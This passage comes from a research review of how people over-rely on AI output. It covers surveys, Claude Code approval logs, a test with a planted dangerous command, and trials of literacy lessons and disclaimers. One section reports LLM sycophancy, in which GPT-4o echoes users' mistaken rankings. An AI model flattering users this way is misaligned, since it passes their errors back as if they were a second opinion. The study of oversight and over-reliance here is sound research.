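estimated error rate = (errors seen + 1) / (answers seen + 2)

With the added numbers, her estimate starts at 50% and doesn't drop to zero after one good answer. After every ten answers, she reconsiders whether to keep checking. After ten answers without an error, her estimate is 1/12, or 8.3%, so she continues. After 20, it is 1/22, or 4.5%, and she stops checking.

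If the true error rate is 8%, the chance that 20 answers in a row are correct is 0.92 to the power of 20, or about 19%. Nearly one user in five would therefore stop checking a system that, by their own standard, still needs checking. Others would stop later, because a user who has seen one error in 40 answers would estimate the error rate at 2/42, or 4.8%. By that point about a quarter of users would have stopped.

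| True error rate | Users who stop after 20 answers | Is stopping right by the 5% standard? | Expected errors in the next 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | Yes | 2 |
| 4% | 44% | Yes | 4 |
| 8% | 19% | No | 8 |
| 15% | 4% | No | 15 |

Experience tends to correct mistaken suspicion of an AI system but not mistaken trust. A user who starts out too suspicious keeps checking and gradually learns that the system is better than she thought. A user who stops checking too early is unlikely to discover her mistake. If the accountant no longer checks and counts every unchecked answer as right, her estimate of the error rate falls to 1/122, or 0.8%, after another 100 answers, even though about eight of them were wrong.

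The calculation so far assumes that a check reveals every error. If checks reveal only 60% of errors, users notice a mistake in 4.8% of the answers they check, and 37% of users notice none in the first 20. Even someone who checked thousands of answers would still underestimate the error rate, putting it at about 4.8%. People with little domain knowledge notice the fewest errors, so they are likely to learn to trust the system fastest.

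Research on older kinds of automation fits this account. Lyell and Coiera (2016) reviewed studies of automation bias and reported that consistently accurate automation produces more of this bias than automation whose accuracy varies. Users who sometimes see a system fail are more likely to remember that it can, which is also why some training deliberately exposes people to errors.

People with more automation bias can still accept fewer errors if the system they use is more accurate. For example, someone who accepts every error from a system that is wrong 2% of the time accepts two errors per 100 answers, while someone who catches half the errors of a system that is wrong 8% of the time accepts four.

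### Office workers' confidence in AI

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described tasks they had done with it, and the researchers kept 936 of these examples. For each one, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the output.

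Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Each additional point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking (coefficient −0.69), equivalent to a drop from a 59% chance to roughly 42%. The odds were about 30% higher for each point of confidence in one's own ability and about 36% higher for each point of confidence in evaluating the output. General trust in generative AI made no measurable difference.

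Akgun and Toker (2026) conclude from these results in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that confidence can be protective or risky, depending on what people are confident about. The results also fit the idea that people learn to trust AI on particular kinds of task. One participant said that ChatGPT "usually gives good answers" to straightforward factual questions.

When explaining why they did not think critically, 83 participants cited trust in and reliance on AI, 55 said the task seemed trivial, and 44 mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota to keep their job. Fifty-eight participants wanted to check the output but had difficulty doing so, for instance because they did not know the subject well enough.

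The survey counted setting goals and improving prompts as critical thinking, as well as checking output. Checking was a large part of it. For example, 125 participants described testing output against objective criteria, such as whether a program ran, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources. The participants reported this themselves, and the researchers had given them examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have encouraged some to say they had done it.

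The survey cannot show that frequent users check less, because everyone in it used AI at least weekly and the researchers did not include frequency of use in their models. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites it as having found that frequent use was associated with lower mental effort, but participants compared the effort of a task with AI to the effort of the same task without it.

That comparison is hard to interpret. Participants said AI reduced the effort of evaluating and quality checking in 55% of the relevant examples and increased it in 16%. For the other five mental activities in the survey, such as recalling facts or combining ideas, AI increased the effort in 4% to 5% of examples. Less effort could mean that AI made checking easier or that people did less of it.

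Confidence in AI could also be either a cause or a result of less critical thinking. Workers who are confident in the AI have less reason to check its output, and if they never check, they see few errors and remain confident. Some of this confidence may be accurate, because AI is more reliable on some tasks than on others.

### Frequency of use and self-rated critical thinking

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in Britain, recruited partly through social media, about how often they use AI. Those who used it more had lower critical thinking scores. The sample was far from typical, since 48% had a doctorate.

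The size of the link is uncertain because the paper lists the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in the next. The first value would account for 24% of the variation in critical thinking scores and the second for 46%. Both values remain in the corrected version of September 2025.

All eight critical thinking questions in Gerlich's printed questionnaire ask people to describe themselves, for instance how often they compare information from several sources, and none has a correct answer. Four of the eight mention AI, including "I question the assumptions underlying the information provided by AI tools". Gerlich describes the scores as a measure of critical thinking skills and says that he drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test, but the survey is better evidence of how much people say they check than of how well they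 think.

The question about frequency gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples of AI tools, so someone who follows a streaming service's suggestions every evening could truthfully report heavy use without ever having used a chatbot.

Gerlich's regression doesn't isolate the effect of use either. In it, people who relied more on AI for decisions had higher critical thinking scores, and people who did more deep thinking had lower ones, even though deep thinking on its own correlated positively with the scores (0.35). Such reversals often occur when predictors overlap heavily, which makes the individual coefficients unreliable. Gerlich also fitted a machine-learning model, which explained 37% of the variation in scores but only about 12% when cross-validated on data held back from the fitting.

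He argues that AI use reduces critical thinking partly because people hand mental work to their devices, a habit called cognitive offloading. In his analysis, offloading accounts for more than half of the total effect (−0.25 of −0.42). However, he measured AI use, offloading and critical thinking at the same time. People who already dislike comparing sources may be drawn to tools that save them the trouble, which would produce the same correlations even if the tools had not changed anybody.

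### Unchecked reliance in 47 countries

The largest survey on the subject is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Desmarais's *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (2025). Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work, 31% of all employees used it weekly or daily, and 66% relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. The 66% presumably refers to employees who use AI, since only 58% of all employees do.

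None of these figures compares daily with occasional users, or trained with untrained ones. Such a comparison would need to distinguish how often people skip checking. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025), 57% "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy", which could mean once or every day.

Frequent users of AI have more chances to rely on unchecked output at least once. Suppose two employees each skip the check on 2% of outputs, and one has used ten outputs while the other has used 200. The chance that they have skipped at least one check is 18% for the first and 98% for the second. Asking people whether they have ever relied on unchecked output would make the frequent user look much less careful, although both check at the same rate. It could also make training look harmful if employers mainly train the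 staff who use AI most.

Trust in AI also fell as chatbots came into common use, which complicates the idea that using AI makes people trust it more. UNLEASH (2025) reports that trust fell from 63% in 2022 to 56% in the later survey, while the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. However, people may distrust AI in general and still stop checking a particular system that has worked well for them.

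### New and experienced users of a coding agent

Software logs don't depend on what people remember or admit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before acting unless the user changed the settings.

New users let Claude run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, according to Anthropic's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

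Anthropic interprets the two increases as users switching from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The Decoder says, less favourably, that experienced users grant the AI more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

Interruptions could have risen simply because experienced users give the agent larger tasks, so each turn lasts longer and leaves more time to interrupt. Someone who interrupts 5% of short turns would interrupt nearly 10% of turns twice as long without being any more watchful.

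More automatic approval also doesn't necessarily mean more trust. Because manual approval was the default, some of the increase may come from users who always wanted fewer prompts and eventually found the setting. Some may also come from cautious users leaving. For example, if half of new users used automatic approval in 10% of sessions and the other half in 30%, the average would be 20%. If the first half stopped using the product, the average would rise to 30% without anyone changing their habits.

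The logs also don't record how many of the agent's actions were wrong. A user might interrupt to stop a serious mistake, or because they have changed their mind about the colour of a button. Without a count of right and wrong actions, researchers cannot calculate over-reliance or discrimination from the logs.

Watching the agent can replace approval only for some actions. A developer can reverse a bad edit after noticing it, but interrupting the agent doesn't help once it has deleted the only copy of a database.

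### A dangerous command among routine ones

Another study by the company did include a known error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was evaluating.

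Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, so over-reliance was 86% if each approval counts as accepting wrong output. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is the most direct evidence here that repeated use leads people to check less, because the researchers knew which command was wrong.

The decline doesn't show whether testers learned to trust the agent, became tired, or started to click out of habit. Anthropic does not say that the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it did not, testers who clicked through prompts without reading them may have been overrepresented among those who had already seen 50.

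Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers approved safe commands. If they approved 97% of them throughout, as ordinary Claude Code users do, they became worse at telling safe commands from dangerous ones during the session, with discrimination (d') falling from about 0.9 to 0.2. If their approval of safe commands rose from 97% to 99.5%, discrimination stayed at about 0.9 and they only became more willing to approve any command, with the acceptance threshold (c) moving from −1.4 to −2.1.

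The testers had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in human review looking poor, because it used the results to argue for auto mode, in which software, not the user, reviews each action. Still, a refusal rate of 13.6% is very low for commands meant to be clearly dangerous.

These results come from a single working session and may not hold over months of use. Developers who return to the agent after a break may read the first few prompts carefully again. If so, part of the decline is temporary, and a year of experience would have a smaller effect than the single-session figures suggest.

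### Whether use changes people

People who trust AI tend to use it more, so heavy users could check less than light users even if using AI didn't change how much anyone checks. This could also explain why, in the nine-country aircraft study, people more familiar with AI switched to its advice more often, up to a point. Heavy users may also check less because they have easier tasks or better models. Tidying up 200 routine emails with AI leaves less to check than drafting five contracts, and people who use AI all day are more likely to pay for a stronger model.

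Following the same people over time would remove some of these differences, because researchers could compare each person's later behaviour with their earlier behaviour. But AI systems improve over the same period. If a programmer checked half of a model's output in January and a quarter of a better model's output in December, the drop might be a sensible response to fewer errors, or it might be larger than the improvement justified.

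A randomised experiment could separate these explanations. An employer could give half of its staff access to an AI system immediately and the other half six months later. After those six months, everybody would do the same tasks with the same version of the system, and researchers would record which right and wrong outputs each person checked and which they accepted.

| Explanation | Expected result in the final test |
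|---|---|
| Use makes people check less | Early users check less and accept more errors |
| Trusting people choose to use AI more | No difference, because chance decided who started early |
| Heavy users have easier tasks or better models | No difference, because everyone has the same tasks and model |
| Use makes people check more selectively | Early users check less but catch as many errors, or more |

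The test would need about the same error rate as the staff's work. If 2% of outputs are wrong at work but half are wrong in the test, early users may look careless when they check as rarely as was reasonable at work. The researchers could also vary how often the system makes visible errors during the six months. If early users check less only when they have seen few errors, learned trust is a better explanation than fatigue or habit.

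If each person saw one planted error, such an experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 17% and 5% in the testers' sessions. Detecting a fall from 15% to 12% with the same probability would take about 2,000 in each group. A cheaper first step would be to repeat the testers' study and randomly decide whether the dangerous command appears after five prompts or after 60.

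### Less checking or more selective checking

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Concentrating on plans is sensible because one decision can stop a whole series of unwanted actions. However, users may also reject an error-free plan because they prefer a different approach. Anthropic does not give these rates separately for new and experienced users, so the rates don't show whether users become more selective with experience.

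Experienced users may also check at a later stage. A developer might let the agent work freely for an hour and then read every changed line. The approval log would show no checking, just as it would for a developer who released the code unread. Distinguishing the two would require records of how they reviewed the finished code, and ideally some faults planted in it.

Developers' own accounts suggest that they are somewhat selective about where they give AI autonomy. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), respondents rated how independently they let coding agents work on 11 activities. They gave high autonomy most often for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), and least often for planning (34%) and for security and compliance (39%). A mistake in a security setting usually does more harm than one in a help page, so this pattern is roughly a sensible allocation of effort.

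Differences between developers were much larger than differences between activities. Some developers gave agents a lot of freedom in most kinds of work, and others supervised them closely in most. These tendencies and the average differences between activities explained about 30% of the variation. The rest is partly measurement error, and some of it may come from developers each watching different activities closely, perhaps the ones where an agent has made mistakes before.

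## Whether short lessons about AI's limitations reduce over-reliance

Researchers can randomly assign people to a short lesson about a chatbot more easily than they can assign them to use one for a year. If the groups are large and the people who had the lesson accept fewer wrong answers, earlier differences, such as in skill or trust, are unlikely to explain the result. The result also matters to schools and employers, because a five-minute text costs almost nothing to hand out.

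### Warnings about predictive models

Before chatbots became common, researchers tried short lessons about AI's limitations with predictive models. A predictive model uses facts about a case to forecast an outcome, such as whether a loan applicant with a given income and debts will repay. It usually works best on cases that resemble its training data. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You’d Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, studied how people rely on a model when cases stop resembling that data, a change called covariate shift. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, report that over-reliance fell significantly when Chiang and Yin's participants read a short warning that the AI performed worse on novel data.

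A warning about a specific kind of case can help people doubt AI output selectively. A nurse who knows that a model was trained on data from adult patients can doubt its predictions for children and still accept the rest. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients are adults, for whom the model is right 90% of the time, and 30 are children, for whom it is right half the time. If she accepts every prediction, she makes 63 + 15 = 78 right decisions. If she judges the children's cases herself and is right 65% of the time, the total rises to 82 or 83. But if she is right in only 40% of those cases, it falls to 75.

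In this example, the same warning helps a nurse who knows more about children than the model does and harms one who knows less. A study that reported only the average effect could miss both results. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) tested literacy lessons with lay people. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) cited earlier research as evidence that tutorials about a specific model can help people match their reliance to its reliability.

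Morrill and Noetel (2023) tried a more general lesson, a five-minute text meant to raise AI literacy. Their preprint is titled *A short-form AI literacy intervention can reduce over-reliance on AI*, and according to Puppart and Aru, under-reliance fell as well. If people accepted more correct outputs and fewer incorrect ones, their discrimination (d') must have risen, whatever happened to their acceptance threshold (c). That would be good evidence that a short lesson can do more than make people suspicious. However, in their one-sentence summary, Puppart and Aru refer to both over- and under-reliance "on incorrect AI recommendations", and rejecting an incorrect recommendation isn't under-reliance, so it is unclear exactly what improved.

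### A text about ChatGPT for Estonian students

Puppart and Aru tested a similar text with an LLM in October 2024. Ten of the 72 Estonian schools they invited took part. They analysed the answers of 36 final-year students, of whom 19 had been randomly assigned to receive the lesson and 17 to go without it.

Both groups read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The lesson group also read that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, and learned how to write a good prompt and what kinds of mistakes it makes. Screenshots showed it failing at simple arithmetic and inventing facts about Estonia's first Olympic silver medallist. The lesson explained that its errors are hard to notice because it sounds confident and can fail at an easy logic problem after explaining quantum physics well. It advised students to ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and verify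 facts in other sources. On average, the lesson group spent 4.3 minutes reading and the comparison group 0.9 minutes.

The students then worked through eight mathematical puzzles written for pupils about five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and four of the eight solutions were wrong. Students decided whether to use each solution and, if not, chose from four other answers.

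The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| | Without the lesson (17 students) | With the lesson (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 38 of 68 (55.9%) | 37 of 76 (48.7%) |
| Right solutions rejected | 13 of 68 (19.1%) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) |
| Good decisions | 85 of 136 (62.5%) | 87 of 152 (57.2%) |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

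The difference in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the difference in under-reliance was (p = .025). To obtain d' and c, let H again be the share of right solutions accepted and F the share of wrong ones. Without the lesson, H is 1 − 0.191 = 0.809 and F is 0.559, so

d' = z(0.809) − z(0.559) = 0.874 − 0.148 ≈ 0.73

c = −(0.874 + 0.148) / 2 ≈ −0.51

With the lesson, H is 0.632 and F is 0.487, so

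d' = z(0.632) − z(0.487) = 0.336 + 0.033 ≈ 0.37

c = −(0.336 − 0.033) / 2 ≈ −0.15

On average, students who had read the lesson rejected one more of the eight solutions than students who hadn't. About 70% of these extra rejections were of correct solutions. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at finding errors.

### How little 36 students can show

The 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the lesson could have halved over-reliance or increased it. Puppart and Aru suggest that a larger study would probably not find a large effect, but their results can't rule one out. They would have needed about 250 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of seven points.

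The interval for under-reliance is also wide, from a rise of 2 points to 33. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the change in d' between −1.0 and 0.3 and the change in c between 0.0 and 0.7. It assumes that the number of right solutions a student accepts is unrelated to the number of wrong ones. The evidence of greater suspicion is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence of worse discrimination, and a modest improvement in discrimination is still possible.

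The published p-value for over-reliance, .236, fits a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test, which the researchers evidently used for under-reliance, would give about .47, and neither value is close to statistically significant.

Puppart and Aru also removed five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson text, all apparently from the lesson group. This weakens the random assignment, because equally impatient students may have stayed in the other group. If impatient students accept more wrong solutions, the removal made the lesson look more effective than it was. It may also have raised under-reliance in the lesson group, since students who took longer over their decisions rejected more solutions, both right and wrong.

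### Why the text may not have helped

Students who had read the lesson felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations. Perhaps they already knew about the limitations, so that part of the lesson added little.

General aversion to ChatGPT fits the data reasonably well, although Puppart and Aru doubt that it explains the result. They argue that aversion should have lowered over-reliance too, but over-reliance did fall, by an uncertain amount. If the lesson had only moved students' threshold for accepting solutions to −0.15, and left their ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones (d') at 0.73, they would have accepted about 42% of the wrong solutions and rejected about 30% of the right ones. The observed rates were 49% and 37%, each about seven points higher, a difference that could be due to chance with only 19 students.

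The lesson also gave students no way to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones. It taught them that ChatGPT can fail at mathematical and logical reasoning, which all eight puzzles required, so a student who took the warning seriously had reason to doubt every solution. Students couldn't use the tips either, because they couldn't ask ChatGPT again from a screenshot, and looking up facts doesn't solve a logic puzzle, so the only useful check was to work through the mathematics.

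Students could have caught some of ChatGPT's errors by reading its solutions closely, without solving the puzzles themselves. In one puzzle about five objects on a scale, ChatGPT calculated that one of them weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. In another, about four children aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, it used an age of 6, and 21 students accepted its answer. The lesson did not give students any practice in reading solutions closely.

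Students who rejected a wrong solution often did not find the right one. Across both groups, students rejected wrong solutions 69 times and then chose the correct answer in 22 of those cases (32%). Picking one of the four options at random would give 25%. Some students had probably noticed an error but still could not solve the puzzle, and others may have rejected the solution on a hunch.

The study's design may have exaggerated under-reliance. Once a student declined ChatGPT's solution, its answer disappeared from the options, to stop students from declining automatically and then choosing it anyway. This also meant that students who declined because they wanted to work out the puzzle themselves before trusting ChatGPT could not give the same answer if they reached it. The lesson may have encouraged this approach, since it ended with a reminder that ChatGPT does not replace thinking. In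 everyday use, students could have checked the solution and then accepted it, losing only time.

### A workshop with practice for French pupils

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils a longer lesson that included practice. Their two-hour workshop at a French middle school taught pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, how LLMs produce text, why they make mistakes, and why a fluent answer still needs checking. The pupils discussed common problems in LLM answers, then worked in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if necessary.

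Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, in most cases GPT-4o mini. They had practised on other subjects in the workshop. A comparison group that had not attended the workshop solved the same problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but three of the prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a generic or incomplete answer. The researchers did not tell the pupils about this.

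| | Without the workshop (40 pupils) | With the workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a well-specified prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Accepted an underspecified prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score (of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The groups differed significantly in how often they accepted underspecified prompts but not in how often they accepted well-specified ones. This suggests the workshop helped pupils tell the two kinds apart, although a direct test of whether its effect differed between them was not significant (p = .228). Clerc and colleagues also calculated d' for each pupil's choice of prompts, which averaged 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .150).

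The study found no difference between the groups in β, another measure of how readily people accept things. But β depends on both the threshold (c) and discrimination (d'), since ln β = c × d'. The group rates in the table give a c of about −0.62 without the workshop and −0.35 with it, so pupils who attended seem to have been warier of prompts in general. Their higher d' offset the difference in c, which left β about the same.

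The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are closer to the question of over-reliance than their acceptance of prompts. An underspecified prompt contains no false statement, and a pupil could use one and then reject the poor answer. After accepting a prompt, pupils rated whether the answer was correct. Those who had attended the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to well-specified and underspecified prompts (odds ratio 2.52, p = .012), which corresponds to an advantage in d' of roughly 0.5.

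This is encouraging evidence that a short lesson can help pupils tell good answers from bad ones, but the comparison includes only prompts that pupils had accepted. Workshop pupils rejected more underspecified prompts, perhaps those with the most obvious gaps, so the answers they judged may have differed from those the other pupils judged.

Among workshop pupils, who had learned to use follow-up questions, asking more of them after accepting an underspecified prompt was associated with final answers that scored about five points higher out of 20. The comparison group showed no such benefit. Untrained pupils also lost about four points when they replaced a well-specified prompt with their own, but workshop pupils lost none. An untrained pupil who is told only to be critical might therefore replace good prompts with worse ones.

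### What the workshop study leaves open

Clerc and colleagues did not measure whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, and the workshop did not aim to teach this. When a pupil asks the same chatbot a follow-up question, the reply can fill a gap in the first answer, but it may also repeat a mistake. The study is therefore better evidence about incomplete answers than about false ones.

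The school could not assign pupils at random, so the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable. One class may have had better science teaching or more interested pupils, and the study did not measure science ability beforehand. Of at least 103 pupils who attended the workshop, 27 missed the test two days later because of end-of-year scheduling, whereas pupils in the comparison group had to attend only once. If the absent pupils were less motivated, their absence raised the workshop group's average, which could explain the small difference of 1.1 points in final scores.

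The comparison group also had no two-hour session of its own. Workshop pupils spent that time with an LLM, so some of their advantage may come from practice with a chatbot rather than from learning about its limitations. The workshop also taught them to revise prompts and ask further questions, so they may have done this in the test partly because they thought the researchers expected it.

Pupils' descriptions of themselves barely predicted how they would act. Answers to a questionnaire about generative AI, which covered trust, attitudes and perceived usefulness, correlated .01 with final scores, and answers to one about awareness of one's own thinking correlated .04. Neither questionnaire robustly predicted which prompts pupils accepted or how often they asked follow-up questions. Pupils' answers about AI barely changed after the workshop, so a school that evaluated the workshop with a questionnaire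 would probably have concluded that it did very little.

### A reminder beside the answer

A disclaimer is an even shorter lesson. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, one group of about 100 people saw the LLM's ordinary advice with an added sentence that began "Remember to verify this information" and warned that the chatbot might not know their full context. The disclaimer did not explain how LLMs work or what kinds of mistakes they make, but it appeared when people needed it, so they did not have to recall a lesson.

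On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer improved the use of advice more than highlighting uncertain words or withholding the explicit answer did. The table shows the share of advice that people followed, excluding trials in which their first answer already matched it. For the jars of beans, people count as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

| | LSAT, no disclaimer | LSAT, disclaimer | Jars, no disclaimer | Jars, disclaimer |
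|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 66% | 71% | 80% | 74% |
| Bad advice followed | 56% | 44% | 61% | 53% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.56 | −0.36 |

On the LSAT questions, nearly all of the change was in discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, and its measure, d', rose by 0.44. On the jars, people became warier but no better at discriminating. Under the two other definitions of reliance that Bo and colleagues used for the jars, d' rose by 0.1 to 0.3.

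People who are prompted to verify an argument can reread the passage and look for a gap in the reasoning, but they have no way to count beans hidden behind other beans. This may explain the difference between the tasks. If so, a reminder helps only where people have some way to check the advice. The participants could not ask the LLM further questions, and the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources, so they could verify the advice only by thinking about it.

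The improvement on the LSAT questions may also be smaller than it looks. Each participant answered only two of them, so each group had roughly 170 usable decisions. The increase in how often participants followed good advice was not significant on its own, and a rough 95% interval for the rise in d' runs from −0.1 to 1.0.

Bo and colleagues warn that a constant disclaimer may stop working as users learn to ignore it. Their participants saw it four times in about ten minutes, while someone using a chatbot at work might see it 40 times a day. The researchers suggest varying the wording or showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. Showing it selectively would also give users some information about which answers to doubt.

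### Lessons about an AI that echoes the user

Some of the errors in an LLM's answer come from the user. LLMs tend to agree with what people tell them even when it is wrong, which is called sycophancy. If someone writes that a medicine is probably safe and asks for confirmation, the LLM may agree, and the person may then mistake its reply for a second opinion.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested a lesson about sycophancy with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items in imaginary survival scenarios, discussed each ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They completed two scenarios before the lesson and two after it. Everyone first watched a short video about AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 28 people watched a video with general advice on writing prompts, while the other 32 watched one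 that taught them to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

Users' mistakes carried over into GPT-4o's advice. Participants' first rankings contained on average 2.2 items that were not among the experts' top choices, and each additional one predicted about 0.26 more such items in GPT-4o's recommendations. Final rankings were worse when the advice repeated more of these mistakes.

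The special lesson did not reduce the share of wrong items that GPT-4o repeated, but compared with the general lesson, it cut the odds that GPT-4o repeated a wrong item at the same position in the ranking by about three quarters. The researchers describe this as an improvement in the AI's advice, but they report no significant effect of the lesson on the accuracy of people's final rankings.

Everyone had heard about sycophancy in the first video, so the experiment compares two sets of prompting tips and cannot show whether knowing about sycophancy is useful. Some of the reduction in copying may also be regression to the mean, since by one measure GPT-4o had echoed the special-lesson group's rankings more closely than the other group's before the lesson.

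Even a fully successful lesson of this kind would reduce the number of errors that reach users, rather than make users reject the errors they see. They would still be unprotected against errors that don't depend on the prompt.

### Larger experiments with other outcomes

Experiments with several hundred people can detect moderate effects, but some of them measured something other than acceptance of wrong output. In one randomised trial, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images, both developed with consumers. They analysed data from 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. The main outcomes were how willing people were to ask ChatGPT questions in lower- and higher-risk health scenarios.

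Willingness to ask a chatbot determines how many errors a person encounters, not how many of them the person accepts. It still matters for safety, because someone with chest pain who calls an ambulance instead of consulting a chatbot does not need to evaluate its answer. Comparing two levels of risk also separates judgement from suspicion, much as d' and c do for outputs. A lesson that taught judgement would lower willingness mainly in the higher-risk scenarios, while one that only caused alarm would lower it about equally in both.

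Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) studied 605 people to see whether interactive tutorials help learners understand fairness, bias and whether training data are representative. In these tutorials, learners test hypotheses about an AI system and observe its behaviour. Understanding these ideas may help a person judge where a system is likely to fail, but a learner could explain why a face recognition system works worse for some groups and still accept a wrong match.

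*Empowering Adults with AI Literacy* (Cao, Lee and Peng, 2025) used five three-minute videos that explained AI and contrasted effective with problematic uses of ChatGPT. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reports that the videos raised people's knowledge of AI and confidence in their ability to use it, compared with a control condition of the same length. Only a test that included wrong answers could show whether this greater confidence makes people more willing to question an answer or more certain that they would notice a mistake without checking.

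### Which kinds of content helped

The explanation of how LLMs work is the part of these lessons with the least support. Both the Estonian text and the French workshop included one, so it cannot account for their different results. The disclaimer did not include one, and d' on the LSAT questions was higher with the disclaimer than without it. Knowing that a chatbot predicts words may still be a useful foundation for more specific advice, but none of these experiments varied only the explanation.

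General lists of limitations have a different weakness, because they give people a reason to doubt every answer, as the Estonian students seem to have done. More specific knowledge can direct attention to particular outputs, as a warning about unfamiliar data could. Similarly, the programmers who knew that Copilot could not access their data file could tell which part of the code was a guess. But a teacher often cannot predict where an LLM will make its next error, particularly after the model has changed.

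| Lesson | Content | d' without / with | c without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for Estonian students | How ChatGPT works, general limitations, tips | 0.73 / 0.37 | −0.51 / −0.15 |
| French workshop, choice of prompts | How LLMs work, general limitations, two hours that included practice | 0.38 / 0.62 | −0.62 / −0.35 |
| Disclaimer, LSAT questions | Reminder to verify | 0.26 / 0.70 | −0.28 / −0.20 |
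| Disclaimer, jars of beans | Reminder to verify | 0.56 / 0.57 | −0.56 / −0.36 |

The figures for the French workshop come from group rates, so they differ slightly from the averages of individual pupils. In all four rows, c is higher with the lesson, so people became at least a little warier each time. Discrimination changed much less consistently.

Practice looks promising because the French pupils learned what to do when an answer was inadequate, not just that answers can be inadequate. But their workshop lasted about 30 times as long as the Estonian students' reading, and the pupils judged prompts and science answers rather than finished solutions to puzzles. Practice alone also isn't always enough. In a study by He and colleagues, practice questions with feedback did not significantly improve people's use of AI advice.

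An experiment could separate these influences by randomly assigning people to one of four half-hour sessions: an explanation of how LLMs work, a list of general limitations, examples of errors on the kind of task being tested, or practice finding such errors. Everyone would then judge the same right and wrong answers, with access to outside sources. If each person saw four wrong answers and over-reliance varied as much as it did among the Estonian students, about 130 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between any two groups.

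Such an experiment would also need to test people more than once. The Estonian students started the puzzles right after reading, the French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and the disclaimer was on the screen with the advice. Repeating the test after three months, with new questions and no mention of the lesson, would show whether people still knew which answers to doubt.

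## Whether longer training and practice with AI errors protect professionals

A five-minute text leaves no time for practice, and many of the people who took short lessons lacked the domain knowledge to judge the output. If training protects anyone from wrong AI output, it should protect doctors who have spent 20 hours learning about LLMs, because they have had time to practise and they know the subject.

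### Trained physicians and flawed advice

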